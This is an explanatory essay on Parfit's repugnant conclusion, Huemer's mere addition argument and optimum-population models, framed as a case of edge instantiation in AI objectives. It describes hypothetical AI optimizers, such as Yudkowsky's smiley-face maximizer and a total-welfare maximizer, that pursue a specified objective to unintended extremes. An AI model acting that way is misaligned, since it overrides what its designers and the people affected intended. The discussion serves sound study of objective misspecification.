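# The Repugnant Conclusion as Edge Instantiation of Total-Welfare Objectives

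## Total welfare, the repugnant conclusion and edge instantiation

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. Its best-known problem is the repugnant conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In AI safety, edge instantiation is the tendency of an objective's maximum to lie at an extreme that its designers did not intend. According to one claim, a powerful artificial agent with the goal of maximizing total welfare would predictably fill the world with an enormous number of barely worthwhile lives, possibly those of small animals or very simple digital minds, and this would be a case of edge instantiation.

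### Total welfare

A welfare level is a number that expresses how good a whole life is for the one living it. Zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding, so a life at 50 is well worth living, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at −20 is worse for the one living it than no life at all. We don't need to settle what the number measures. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, gives one version of the total view in terms of happiness and another in terms of whatever makes life worth living, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

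The total-welfare objective is the instruction to make the sum of all welfare levels as large as possible:

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N = Σ wᵢ

Here N is the number of individuals who ever live and wᵢ is the welfare level of individual i. If everyone has the same level w, the sum is N × w. The objective is based on the total view, the ethical theory that one world is better than another when its sum is higher. One can raise W either by improving a life that exists anyway or by adding a life above zero. The two count equally, so raising someone from 40 to 50 adds as much to W as creating a new individual at level 10.

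The formula needs a common scale on which any two lives have a precise distance from zero and from each other. Parfit assumed such precision in 1986 for convenience, but he did not believe in it. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) based his attempt to escape the conclusion on the idea that very different lives are only imprecisely comparable. But an agent that maximizes a sum needs precise numbers, so anyone who writes down the objective is assuming that precision.

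### Parfit's worlds A and Z

Parfit's original statement, quoted in full in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius, 2013), concerns any population of ten billion or more people who all live very well. According to Parfit, we can always imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things being equal, although the lives in it are "barely worth living". Parfit calls the first world A and the second Z. The condition that other things are equal sets aside further differences between the worlds, such as injustice in one of them.

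The total view leads from A to Z through repeated steps, each of which doubles the population and lowers everyone's welfare level by 40%. If world A has 10 billion people at level 100, its total welfare is 1 trillion. World B has 20 billion people at level 60, for a total of 1.2 trillion, so the total view ranks it above A. In Parfit's image, two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle. World C has 40 billion people at level 36, for a total of 1.44 trillion. Each step multiplies the total by 1.2. After nine steps there are 5.12 trillion people at a level just above 1, and the total is about 5.16 trillion, more than five times that of A.

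The intermediate worlds make the argument easier to follow, but the total view implies the repugnant conclusion without them. On this view, a population at welfare level w is better than A if it has more than 1 trillion divided by w people. At level 1 that takes just over a trillion people, and at level 0.01 just over a hundred trillion. For any level above zero, however low, some finite population is large enough.

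In 1986 Parfit imagined the lives in Z as having no suffering and almost nothing good, only "muzak and potatoes". He pictured Z's total welfare as a vast heap of milk bottles with one drop in each. The 2016 paper distinguishes several versions of Z. In Roller-Coaster Z, people have everything good in the lives of A, but also so much bad that their lives are barely positive. In Short-Lived Z, they live about as long as some flowers bloom. Parfit thought the conclusion significantly less repugnant in this version, because some of the best things in life would still exist. Drab Z is the muzak-and-potatoes world, which he had come to think he had described too simply. People like us living there would either find inner resources that made their lives fairly good (he mentions composing long poems) or find their lives worse than nothing, so he asked the reader to suppose that the inhabitants of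 Drab Z are psychologically much simpler beings.

That revision matters for what an optimizer might do. A barely worthwhile life may belong to a being like us in poor conditions, or it may be the best life possible for a being with a small mind. A sum of welfare levels does not distinguish between the two.

Venkatesh notes in *Repugnance and Perfection* that Parfit found the conclusion "very hard to accept". Most people share this reaction, though some philosophers accept the conclusion. Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid it. Parfit argued in 1986 that one must reject the broader idea that enough additional worthwhile life can outweigh any loss of quality. He also gave a separate argument, based on the mere addition of worthwhile lives, that leads toward Z without appealing to totals.

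### Edge instantiation

*Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, describes a problem that can arise when someone has an outcome X in mind and gives an agent a scoring function F that seems to score X highly. On many classes of problems, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the solution space, so the solution that maximizes F may be a very unnatural instance of X, or not an instance of X at all.

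Yudkowsky's main example begins with a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. An AI could learn to recognize smiles from pictures, and Hibbard meant the smiles to come with human happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would instead cover the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces.

Suppose the AI has a fixed mass M of material and each face takes a mass m. Its score is the number of faces, M/m, so every reduction in m raises the score. If the faces are solid and keep their proportions, halving the diameter cuts the mass to an eighth and yields eight times as many. The AI goes on shrinking them until it reaches the edge, where any further reduction would leave something that no longer meets its criterion for a smiling face. The argument doesn't require malice or a misreading of the instruction, and Yudkowsky distinguishes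 the result from ambiguity. An AI that picked at random among all the things that might count as smiles would sometimes surprise us, but one that picks the highest-scoring option will systematically go to the far end of the range.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if we care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In the smiling faces example, the objective depends on the number of faces, and the remaining variables include their size and whether anybody is happy.

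The qualifier "often" matters here. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that Russell's claim is not obviously true. The claim is likely to hold when the optimization pushes the k variables themselves to values that don't occur naturally, but may not when they need only reach plausible values. The smiling faces example suggests why. The optimizer minimizes the size of each face because large faces use up material that could become more faces. It has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect how many faces it can make, such as their colour if all pigments require the same resources.

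Edge instantiation is a special case of a wider problem, which *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes more formally. A programmer cares about V but gives the AI an objective U. Among the options she can think of, the best by U is also good by V, so she concludes that an AI with objective U will be beneficial. But the AI searches a larger set of options, including one she never considered that has a higher U and a much lower V than her favourite.

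Arbital's example is a real proposal that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He suggested that the best goal for an AI would be to increase the compression of its sensory data over time, and he expected this goal to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky answered from the audience that an AI could achieve far greater gains in compression with a device that encrypts highly regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

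The evidence for all this is limited. Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis, including the claim that the problem would persist after most simple patches, and he supports it with thought experiments and past proposals like Hibbard's. Those proposals show that capable people overlook extreme options when they choose an objective, but they don't show how an actual system would behave.

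### From faces to lives

A total-welfare objective can lead to the same kind of result with lives instead of faces. Someone writes down the objective with familiar improvements in mind, such as less disease and poverty and more people who flourish. But the optimizer can also use the same resources to support far more individuals, each of whom gets less. If that produces a larger total, it will keep reducing each individual's share, as the AI in Yudkowsky's example keeps shrinking the faces, until each life gets only the minimum resources needed for positive welfare. This may not be visible while the agent is weak. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that can at first produce smiles only by making people happy will seem to work as intended, and that the extreme option becomes available later.

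The parallel is inexact because the size of a face is not part of the count of faces, whereas the welfare of each life is a term in the sum. Halving everyone's welfare therefore raises the total only if the population more than doubles. But the sum does not constrain how welfare is divided among individuals. One life at 1,000 counts as much as a thousand lives at 1, so in principle the maximum could lie at either extreme. In an objection to utilitarianism, Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being who would gain more happiness from any resource than everyone else would lose by giving it up. The greatest sum would then come from giving this being everything. Parfit set the example aside because we cannot imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as ours. He called the population of Z another utility monster, and one that we can imagine. Either monster could maximize the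 sum, depending on how resources translate into welfare.

We therefore need to distinguish ranking from selection. A ranking says which of two worlds is better, while a selection is the best world among those the optimizer can bring about. The repugnant conclusion is about ranking. Parfit thought in 1986 that nobody could in practice face a choice between A and Z, since the world's resources are limited, but he denied that this helps the total view. If a principle ranks a terrible outcome above a good one, our inability to produce the terrible outcome is no defence of the principle. That is a fair reply when the question is whether the principle is true, but predicting what an optimizer would do also requires knowing which worlds it can bring about. Suppose the resources that sustain A's ten billion people at level 100 could sustain only 500 billion at level 1. The total view still ranks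 a Z of 5 trillion above A, but the optimizer cannot build that Z. The Z it can build has half of A's total, so it selects A over that Z. Budolfson and Spears (2022) similarly observe in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that theories that rank A and Z differently can still recommend the same climate policy, because the feasible options are few and tightly bounded. A powerful optimizer would have many more options than a government, which makes the ranking more likely to matter but does not settle which world the optimizer would select.

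The claim that a total-welfare objective leads by edge instantiation to a world like Z therefore has four premises, and it stands or falls with them:

1. The objective counts every positive life as a gain, without limit. A new life at level 1 adds 1 to the score whether ten individuals exist already or ten trillion.
2. The optimizer can trade quality of life for number of lives. It can decide how many individuals there will be, of what kind, and how much each of them gets.
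3. Meagre or small lives yield the most welfare per unit of resource. If a life at level 100 costs fifty times as much as a life at level 1, the better lives give more welfare for the same outlay. If it costs two hundred times as much, the poorer ones do.
4. The resulting world is not what the objective's authors meant.

The first three premises together imply what the optimizer would select. The fourth is needed to make that selection a case of edge instantiation, and it depends on what the objective's authors value. Yudkowsky's entry lists the complexity of human values among its assumptions. If our values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be what we wanted. The total view is about as simple as an ethical theory can be, so the fourth premise may be false for an author who sincerely holds that view and knew about Z before writing the objective.

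## How mere addition leads to a vast population of barely worthwhile lives

Parfit's argument from mere addition reaches worlds like Z without summing welfare across populations of different sizes, and people who reject the total view accept most of the argument's premises. An author who dislikes where a total-welfare objective leads therefore may not avoid such worlds by writing an objective that isn't a sum.

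### The argument

Parfit began in 1986 with two worlds, A and A+. A+ contains the same people as A, at the same level, plus another group who are worse off but have lives well worth living. He placed the two groups on either side of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so that the inequality between them involved no injustice. He asked only whether the extra group makes A+ worse than A, and thought that most of us couldn't honestly say it would have been better if these people had never existed. The environment then changes so that the better-off group loses something and the worse-off group gains more, until both live at the same level. The resulting world, B, has twice A's population, all of them worse off than the people in A. Most people's ordinary principles about benefits and equality favour the change from A+ to B. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then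 B is not worse than A, yet most of us believe that B is worse. Parfit called this conflict the mere addition paradox.

"Not worse" is weaker than what the repugnant conclusion requires, namely that the larger population is better. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes the gap by letting the original people gain a little when the new people are added. His argument has three premises:

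1. **Dominance addition:** if we make everyone in a world better off and also add people with worthwhile lives, the result is a better world. (Huemer's own name for this is the Benign Addition Principle.)
2. **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** if two worlds have the same population, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, then that world is better.
3. **Transitivity:** if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

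All three principles concern only how good a world is in terms of welfare. In Huemer's example, world A has one million people at level 100. A+ has the same million at 101, plus 99 million others at level 1. Z has all 100 million at level 3. By dominance addition, A+ is better than A. Z has the same population as A+, with equal shares and an average of 3 instead of 2, so by non-anti-egalitarianism it is better than A+. By transitivity, Z is better than A. The same argument works for any starting population and any welfare level above zero in Z, which gives the repugnant conclusion.

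The argument compares total welfare only between A+ and Z, which contain the same number of people. The total view and the average view therefore rank them the same way, so one can accept that step without being a totalist.

### Seven rounds of improvement

A single drop from 100 to 3 may look suspicious, so we can take smaller steps. We start with 10 people at level 100. In each round, we add as many people as already exist, at 1% of the current level, and raise the existing people's level by half a percent. We then equalize everyone at 51% of the level at which the round began.

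In the first round, the addition gives us 10 people at 100.5 and 10 at level 1, for a total of 1,015. Equalizing then gives us 20 people at 51, for a total of 1,020. Dominance addition supports the first change and non-anti-egalitarianism the second. The later rounds repeat the pattern:

| After round | People | Welfare level | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 51 | 1,020 |
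| 2 | 40 | 26.0 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 80 | 13.3 | 1,061 |
| 4 | 160 | 6.8 | 1,082 |
| 5 | 320 | 3.5 | 1,104 |
| 6 | 640 | 1.8 | 1,126 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 0.9 | 1,149 |

Each round doubles the population and roughly halves the welfare level, so total welfare rises by 2%. Nothing in the premises stops the process here. Another seven rounds would produce 163,840 people at a welfare level of about 0.008.

We could also get from the first row to the last in a single round. We would raise the original 10 people to 100.5, add 1,270 people at level 0.1, and then equalize everyone at 0.9. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,132 and then to 1,149. As Huemer points out, a suitable A+ exists whenever Z has even a slightly greater total than A. We can construct it by dividing part of the surplus between the original people and the new ones.

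Huemer takes this to suggest that the total view is correct, but the three premises don't establish this. An objective that added a flat bonus of 5 to each life's welfare level would also satisfy all three, and it would favour large populations even more strongly than the total view does. The premises do establish that a larger population with equal shares is better whenever its total is higher.

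### Stepwise search and direct comparison

The table could be the log of a simple search in which an agent starts with the 10 people and repeatedly considers a change, adopting it if the result is better. A human reviewer who judges each change by dominance addition and non-anti-egalitarianism approves all of them. By transitivity, she has then approved the end point, where 1,280 barely worthwhile lives replace 10 excellent ones. An optimizer with a total-welfare objective can skip the steps and directly compare the starting welfare total of 1,000 with the final total of 1,149.

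Any objective that satisfies the three premises ranks the 1,280 people above the 10, even if its author never wrote it as a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) points out more generally that this is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare at least matters when all other things are equal.

An actual search might not follow this sequence. Every round also allows other improvements, such as raising both groups instead of levelling them, and an optimizer that looks for the largest available gain might choose one of those. Which gains are available depends on the resources that lives require.

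*Integral versus differential ethics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways to respond to an argument of this kind. A "differential" reasoner accepts the end point because each step seems to be an improvement, while an "integral" reasoner rejects some step because the end point seems worse than the start. The post leans toward integral reasoning, but its sequel, *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, acknowledges that the rejected step is then "just a relatively arbitrary barrier". Nothing about round four in the table, for example, makes it a natural place to stop. The sequel still suggests that integral criteria might be useful for AI. A system could follow plausible local criteria, with global criteria that override them if they go too far. In our example, the system would compare each new world with the original 10 people as well as with its predecessor. This could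 stop the search, but someone would first have to define "too far".

Parfit argued that a belief's conflict with the other two is not enough reason to reject it, since the same could be said against each of the three. To escape the paradox by claiming that A+ is worse than A, we would have to find A+ worse before considering the rest of the argument.

It is unclear how many people find all three premises convincing. *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion* reports a small informal survey in which 14 respondents gave median probabilities of 85.5% to dominance addition, 90% to non-anti-egalitarianism and 98% to transitivity. Only six of them also gave a probability for the repugnant conclusion, and their median was 27.5%. When the probabilities that each of these six gave to the premises are multiplied together, the median product is also 27.5%, so they seem to have doubted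 the premises, taken together, about as much as the conclusion.

### Objections to adding and equalizing

Huemer supports dominance addition with the more general principle that one world is better than another if every being who would exist in either would, out of self-interest, rationally prefer it. The original million prefer welfare level 101 to 100, and the added 99 million would rather live at level 1 than not live at all. The original million would still gain if we counted only the welfare of people who exist in both worlds, as some philosophers think we should.

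One might still object to the inequality that the newcomers bring. To succeed, this objection must show that the inequality makes it bad that these people ever lived, although their lives are worth living and harm nobody. Parfit also described a world in which the extra people are innocent victims of torture who all wish they had never existed. We can easily judge that world to be worse than A, so we can't say that adding people always makes two worlds impossible for us to compare.

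Another objection is that the argument involves a trick. The original people are no worse off when the others appear, but by the time we reach B they have lost a great deal. Parfit replied by removing the time order. Suppose that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century, with neither group there first, and that it never turned into B. Most people would still say that it would not have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and that a change to B would have been an improvement.

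The average view, critical-level views and the best-known variable-value views all reject dominance addition. In Huemer's example, average welfare falls from 100 to 2 when the 99 million people join. These views imply the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add some lives of suffering than a larger number of worthwhile ones.

Fewer people object to the equalizing step. In round one of our example, 10 people lose 49.5 each and 10 others, who were far worse off, gain 50 each. To call this a change for the worse, we would have to give more weight to the loss of the best-off than to the larger gain of as many worse-off people. Parfit called this the Elitist View and thought most of us would reject it. One reader of *Integral versus differential ethics* rejects the step because redistributing happiness can be net negative. Many redistributions are, but non-anti-egalitarianism covers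 only those that raise the total.

In *Against Equality and Priority* (2012), Huemer starts from nearly the same three premises and concludes that equality has no intrinsic value, and that a benefit to the worse-off adds no more to the value of the world than an equal benefit to the better-off. So egalitarians who accept the equalizing step because they think equality is good in itself may not be able to keep that reason if they accept all three premises.

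### Giving up transitivity

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and that a person who doesn't exist in a world has no welfare level there. Applying this view to Huemer's three worlds produces a cycle. A+ is better than A, because the original million gain and nobody loses. Z is better than A+, because the two worlds contain the same people, and the gains are larger than the losses and go to the worse-off. But A is better than Z, because the original million fall from 100 to 3, and the other 99 million have no welfare level in A to compare with their level in Z.

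Larry Temkin cites this kind of pattern as a reason to reject transitivity. On his Essentially Comparative View, which he discusses in *Reply to Horta* (2014), the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on the alternative we compare it with. Whether the same people exist in both worlds could be one such factor. If Temkin is right, we can accept both steps of the mere addition argument and still deny that Z is better than A.

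One of Huemer's two arguments against this is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little each time to swap A for C, C for B and then B for A, and would end up with A again but less money. Some philosophers reply that it isn't always rational to choose the better of two options.

His other argument doesn't involve choice. It uses four unrelated goods, where A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. Having both A and C seems better than having both B and D, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But having both B and D also seems better than having both A and C, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Each pair would then be better than the other, which is absurd. The argument assumes that, when the parts of a combination don't interact, one combination is better than another if each of its parts is better than the matching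 part of the other. *Mereological Dominance and the Logic of Better-Than* (Goodrich, 2016) concludes that defenders of non-transitivity have a plausible response, so this argument may not settle the matter.

Even if betterness can be cyclic, an optimizer can't maximize a cyclic ranking, because no assignment of scores puts A+ above A, Z above A+ and A above Z. A search that accepts every improvement would go from A to A+ to Z and back to A endlessly. An author who agrees with Temkin would therefore need a further rule for choosing among three or more worlds, and the optimizer's selection would depend on that rule.

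### Imprecise comparisons

Parfit accepted that "better than" is transitive but denied that "not worse than" is. In his 2016 example, being a fairly successful writer might be not worse for you than being a doctor, which might be not worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the fairly successful writer is plainly worse than being the slightly more successful one. Parfit thought that careers differ too much in kind for there to be any exact truth about how they compare, even if we knew all the facts.

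Imprecision could block the argument in its original form, because each of the seven rounds might produce a world that is not worse than the one before, while the seventh world is still worse than the first. But it doesn't help with the single large round. If the 1,280 people are better off as a population with equal shares than with unequal shares, the world of the original 10 can be better than the equal world only if the addition made things worse. Imprecision is also incompatible with Huemer's version unless we deny that A+ is better than A even when everyone gains.

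Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, examines an exact version of the idea, called critical-band utilitarianism. It replaces the point at which a life begins to count as an improvement with a band of levels, and ranks one world at least as high as another only if

Σ (wᵢ − c)

is at least as great for every level c in the band. Let the band run from 0 to 5 and take the first round of our example. At c = 0 the score rises from 1,000 to 1,020, and at c = 5 it falls from 950 to 920. So neither world is at least as good as the other, and the search has no improvement to accept.

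The same holds between the first row and the last. At c = 0 the 1,280 people score higher, 1,149 to 1,000, and at c = 5 they score lower, about −5,250 to 950. The band thus avoids the claim that Z is better than A, but it doesn't support the belief most people want to keep, that A is better than Z. Nebel calls the claim that A is not better than Z the weak repugnant conclusion. The ranking therefore doesn't rule out Z for an optimizer, and something else must decide between the two.

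Nebel also agrees with the philosopher John Broome that the band is ad hoc. Imprecision is plausible where different values conflict, as they did for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the war and caring for his mother. But adding a good life doesn't seem to make the world worse in any way, so there is no conflict to explain the imprecision.

### The best things in life

Parfit tried to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by combining imprecision with a claim about quality. In his 2016 paper, he held that worthwhile lives always add value and that this value never diminishes, but that enough lives of high quality are better than any number of lives that are in certain ways much less good. In an earlier illustration, people lose Mozart's music in the move from A to B, Haydn's in the move to C, and Venice after that, until they have only muzak and potatoes, and no quantity of these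 makes up for the losses.

Huemer objects that this view is highly anti-egalitarian, since it could make Mozart for a few more important than food, shelter and medical care for millions. Parfit distinguished caring about the best things in life from caring most about the best-off people. But we can care about the best things without favoring the best-off only if those things survive when welfare is equalized, and they are lost in a descent toward Z.

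Huemer also asks where the gap lies. Mozart is only slightly better than Haydn, and someone who has heard Mozart is only slightly better off than someone who has heard only Haydn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a general form of this worry, due to Arrhenius. It concerns a long sequence of kinds of days, from wonderful to drab, in which neighbouring kinds differ by as little as a pinprick. If some number of wonderful days is better than any number of drab ones, then somewhere in the sequence there must be a kind of day such that a certain number of those days cannot be outweighed by any number of the slightly worse days next to them. Otherwise, enough days of each kind could outweigh any number of the kind just above it, and by transitivity enough drab days could outweigh any number of wonderful ones.

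Parfit needed imprecision here so that he could say that, at the break, no number of the slightly worse days is better, without ranking the slightly better days above them. There would be a zone of imprecise comparisons between Mozart and Haydn instead of a sharp line. In our table, one might hold that the worlds at 26 and 7 are only imprecisely comparable, while the world at 100 is clearly better than the world at 0.9, however many people it contains.

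*Weak Superiority, Imprecise Equality and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) finds that this softens the discontinuities but blurs the difference between the options. It also argues that Parfit's assumption of non-diminishing value makes his view imply a much stronger one. Ordinary addition suggests how that could happen. Suppose a million excellent lives are better than any number of drab lives, but some number k of drab lives would outweigh one excellent life. If value adds up without diminishing, a million times k drab lives should outweigh the million excellent ones, which contradicts the first claim. So even one excellent life would have to be better than any number of drab ones, which is much harder to believe.

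Some people do find claims of this kind intuitive, at least for pleasures. Huemer, however, reports that he has no intuition that fifty years of ecstasy is better than any amount of mild pleasure. He also notes that the intuition seems to fade for others when the ecstasy is brief, since a second of it seems worth less than a thousand years of mild pleasure.

Nebel suggests keeping the total view but giving welfare more than one dimension, so that no number of barely worthwhile lives adds up to more than a population of excellent lives. Such an objective would no longer be a single number. In its simplest form, an optimizer would compare worlds by the higher goods first and use the lower ones only to break ties. It would rank the 10 people above the 1,280, but it would also give up any amount of ordinary comfort for the smallest gain in the higher goods.

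## What maximizes total welfare when resources are limited

The total view ranks a large enough Z above A, but an optimizer can only choose a Z it can build. When resources are limited, each additional life leaves less for the others, and at some point adding lives may destroy more welfare than it creates. That point determines how far an optimizer with a total-welfare objective will trade quality of life for number of lives.

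In *Optimum population size*, Hilary Greaves follows Huemer in distinguishing the theoretical repugnant conclusion from a practical one. The practical version is that for any feasible world and any welfare level above zero, there is a better feasible world in which nobody lives above that level. Greaves thinks this is arguably harder to accept than the theoretical version, but she denies that the total view implies it. She expects average welfare to rise with population at first, because a tiny society can't support specialists such as doctors and printers, and later to fall because of crowding and shortages. If so, total welfare peaks at a finite population, where average welfare will be close to zero only under quite special assumptions.

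Greaves writes about humans on Earth. The curve may have a different shape for an optimizer that can redesign lives, so we need to know which shapes lead to Z.

### The optimum condition

The simplest case is what Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, call a pure population problem. There is a fixed amount R of a single resource, and a planner divides it equally among N lives. Each life gets c = R/N, and w(c) is the welfare level that this share buys. Equal shares are the best choice for any given N if each extra unit of resource adds less to a life than the unit before, since moving a unit from a richer life to a poorer one then raises the sum. Total welfare is

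W = N × w(R/N)

One more life adds w(c) to the sum. It also takes resources c away from everyone else, which lowers their combined welfare by about c × w′(c), where w′(c) is the welfare that one more unit would add to a life that already has c. The optimizer keeps adding lives as long as the gain is larger than the loss, and it stops where the two are equal:

w(c) = c × w′(c)

We can also derive this condition by substituting N = R/c into total welfare, which gives R × w(c)/c. The optimizer can't change R, so it chooses the share c that maximizes w(c)/c, the welfare per unit of resource.

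The condition does not depend on R, so doubling the resources doubles the number of lives and leaves each of them exactly as well off as before. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, this proportional scaling is unique to the total view, critical-level views, and variants of these that transform each welfare level before adding. A total-welfare optimizer that doubles its resources therefore won't spend any of the increase on making lives better, unless the new resources also change how many resources a life requires.

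### The running example

Suppose that welfare depends on resources as follows:

w(c) = ln(c/c₀)

Here c₀ is the subsistence level, the share of resources at which a life's welfare is zero. A smaller share makes welfare negative. Each doubling of a life's share adds 0.69 to its welfare, so the rich need far more additional resources than the poor for an equal gain. Let R be 10¹² × c₀, enough to keep a trillion individuals at zero welfare.

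For this function, w′(c) = 1/c, so c × w′(c) is always 1, and the condition becomes ln(c/c₀) = 1. The optimal share is e × c₀, or about 2.72 times the subsistence share. At that share, the resources support about 3.7 × 10¹¹ lives, all at welfare level 1.

| Lives | Share of each (× c₀) | Welfare level | Total welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10¹² | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 13.8 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
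| 10 billion | 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 billion | 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ |
| **368 billion** | **2.72** | **1** | **3.7 × 10¹¹** |
| 500 billion | 2 | 0.69 | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 900 billion | 1.11 | 0.11 | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone at level 1 has almost three times the resources that a neutral life requires. Level 1 doesn't mean "barely worth living" here, because this scale differs from the one on which Parfit's excellent lives stood at 100. The optimizer therefore moves only part of the way from A to Z, but level 1 is still well below what most people would want for the future. An author who pictured ten billion people, each with a hundred times the resources a neutral life requires, would get 37 times as many people, each with less than a quarter of the welfare.

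The total view still ranks many Z worlds above this optimum. About 37 trillion lives at level 0.01 would have the same total, so any larger number at that level would be better. But those lives would need 37 times the available resources, and an optimizer with that much would instead create 37 times as many lives as in the optimum, all at level 1.

The logarithm is only one possible curve. Greaves considers a family that economists often use, in which the value of an extra unit of resource falls in proportion to c raised to the power −η. The logarithm is the case η = 1. The optimal share for the whole family is

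c = η^(1/(η−1)) × c₀

As η approaches 1, the multiplier approaches e. Greaves takes 1.5 to 4 as the plausible range for η, which gives an optimal share of about 2.25 to 1.6 times the subsistence cost. She notes that this is counterintuitive if we think people in the best world should have many times the subsistence cost, but she isn't sure we do.

But a share close to subsistence can still give a welfare level well above zero. With η = 2, we can write the welfare function as 1 − c₀/c, which never exceeds 1 however large the share. The optimal share is 2c₀, which gives a welfare level of 0.5, half the maximum. With η = 4, welfare at the optimal share is three quarters of the maximum. In these cases, the benefit of extra resources falls so quickly that a small share already provides much of the welfare that resources can provide.

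Greaves calls a fixed stock of resources unrealistic for a human society, because people produce as well as consume. If a newcomer's work adds to output, she reduces what is left for the others only by the difference between what she consumes and what she adds, so the best population is larger than with a fixed stock. Its size depends heavily on the constants we assume. In one of Greaves's illustrations, changing them moves the best population from five thousand to 500 trillion. A fixed stock may be a better model for an optimizer that already controls all the matter and energy within its reach and has machines to do the work, because another life would then add nothing to the stock. Greaves also reports a result by the economist Partha Dasgupta for a model with saving and investment over time. If production has decreasing returns to scale, the best path tends towards a constant population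 with the same ratio of consumption to subsistence cost as with a fixed stock.

### Lives without a subsistence cost

The subsistence cost is what stops the optimizer from dividing the resources further. Suppose instead that welfare is the square root of c, so that any share above zero, however small, supports a life worth living. Total welfare is then

N × √(R/N) = √(N × R)

Total welfare grows without limit as N increases. With a trillion units of resource, a trillion lives have a welfare of 1 each, for a total of 10¹², while a hundred trillion lives have a welfare of 0.1 each, for a total of 10¹³. Each hundredfold increase in population divides the welfare of each life by ten and multiplies the total by ten. The optimum condition has no solution, because √c is always twice c × w′(c), so the gain from another life always exceeds the loss to the others. This is the practical repugnant conclusion.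 An actual optimizer would stop only at the smallest share that can support a life, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's example stops at the smallest thing that still counts as a smiling face.

If we restore a subsistence requirement c₀, so that welfare is √c − √c₀, the optimum returns at c = 4c₀. Each life then has a welfare of √c₀, which can be tiny. If c₀ is 0.0001, for example, it is 0.01. With the logarithm, welfare at the optimum is 1 whatever the value of c₀, and lowering c₀ only increases the number of lives. Whether the optimizer ends up near Z therefore depends on the whole welfare curve, which we know little about even for humans.

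If each extra unit of resources adds more welfare than the last, the optimizer goes to the opposite extreme and gives everything to a few very well-off beings, or to a single one like Nozick's utility monster.

### Accepting the conclusion without selecting Z

In the LessWrong post *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong shows that a view can imply the repugnant conclusion and still favor a small population of excellent lives. He describes a view that ranks some huge world Y of drab lives above a happy world X. The same view might rank a slightly larger version of X as a better use of Y's resources. Some still larger drab world would rank above that version of X, but happy lives might again be a better use of that world's resources. An optimizer with this objective would then never build a drab world.

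Armstrong's example is an objective that multiplies average welfare by the logarithm of population size. It implies the repugnant conclusion because the logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough population can make up for any loss in average welfare. In the running example the score is

(27.6 − ln N) × ln N

since ln(10¹²) = 27.6 and average welfare is 27.6 − ln N. The score is highest when the two factors are equal, at 13.8. That gives a million lives at welfare 13.8, each with a million times the subsistence cost. Their score is about 191, while the 368 billion lives that maximize total welfare score only about 27. To beat the million at level 1, a population would need about 10⁸³ members.

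More resources also have a different effect here. If R grows a hundredfold, maximizing this objective yields ten times as many lives, each with ten times the resources. A reader of the post puts the general point in terms of magnitude and direction. Ranking Y above X may only mean preferring a world with more resources, which leaves open how best to use any given amount.

This doesn't help the total view, which selects the 368 billion. It also doesn't help people who accept the repugnant conclusion along with all three premises of the mere addition argument. Under those premises, a larger population with equal shares is better whenever its total is higher. Every population in the table with fewer than 368 billion lives has a lower total, so an objective that satisfies all three premises can't select any of them. Armstrong's example avoids this by violating dominance addition. Ten people at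 level 100 score 230, but the score falls to 152 if they rise to 100.5 and ten others join them at level 1.

### Choosing among kinds of life

So far the optimizer has chosen only how many lives to create. It may also be able to choose among kinds of life, such as humans, other animals and digital minds of various designs. Each kind has its own welfare curve and its own best ratio of welfare to resources. If we write ρ₁ for the best ratio of kind 1 and r₁ for the resources that go to it, and so on for the others, total welfare is

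W = ρ₁r₁ + ρ₂r₂ + … + ρₖrₖ, where r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ = R

Moving one unit of resource from kind 2 to kind 1 changes total welfare by ρ₁ − ρ₂. The change is the same for every unit, so if kind 1 has the highest ratio, the optimizer keeps moving resources to it until the other kinds have none. In general, a linear objective under a linear limit has its maximum at a corner of the feasible region.

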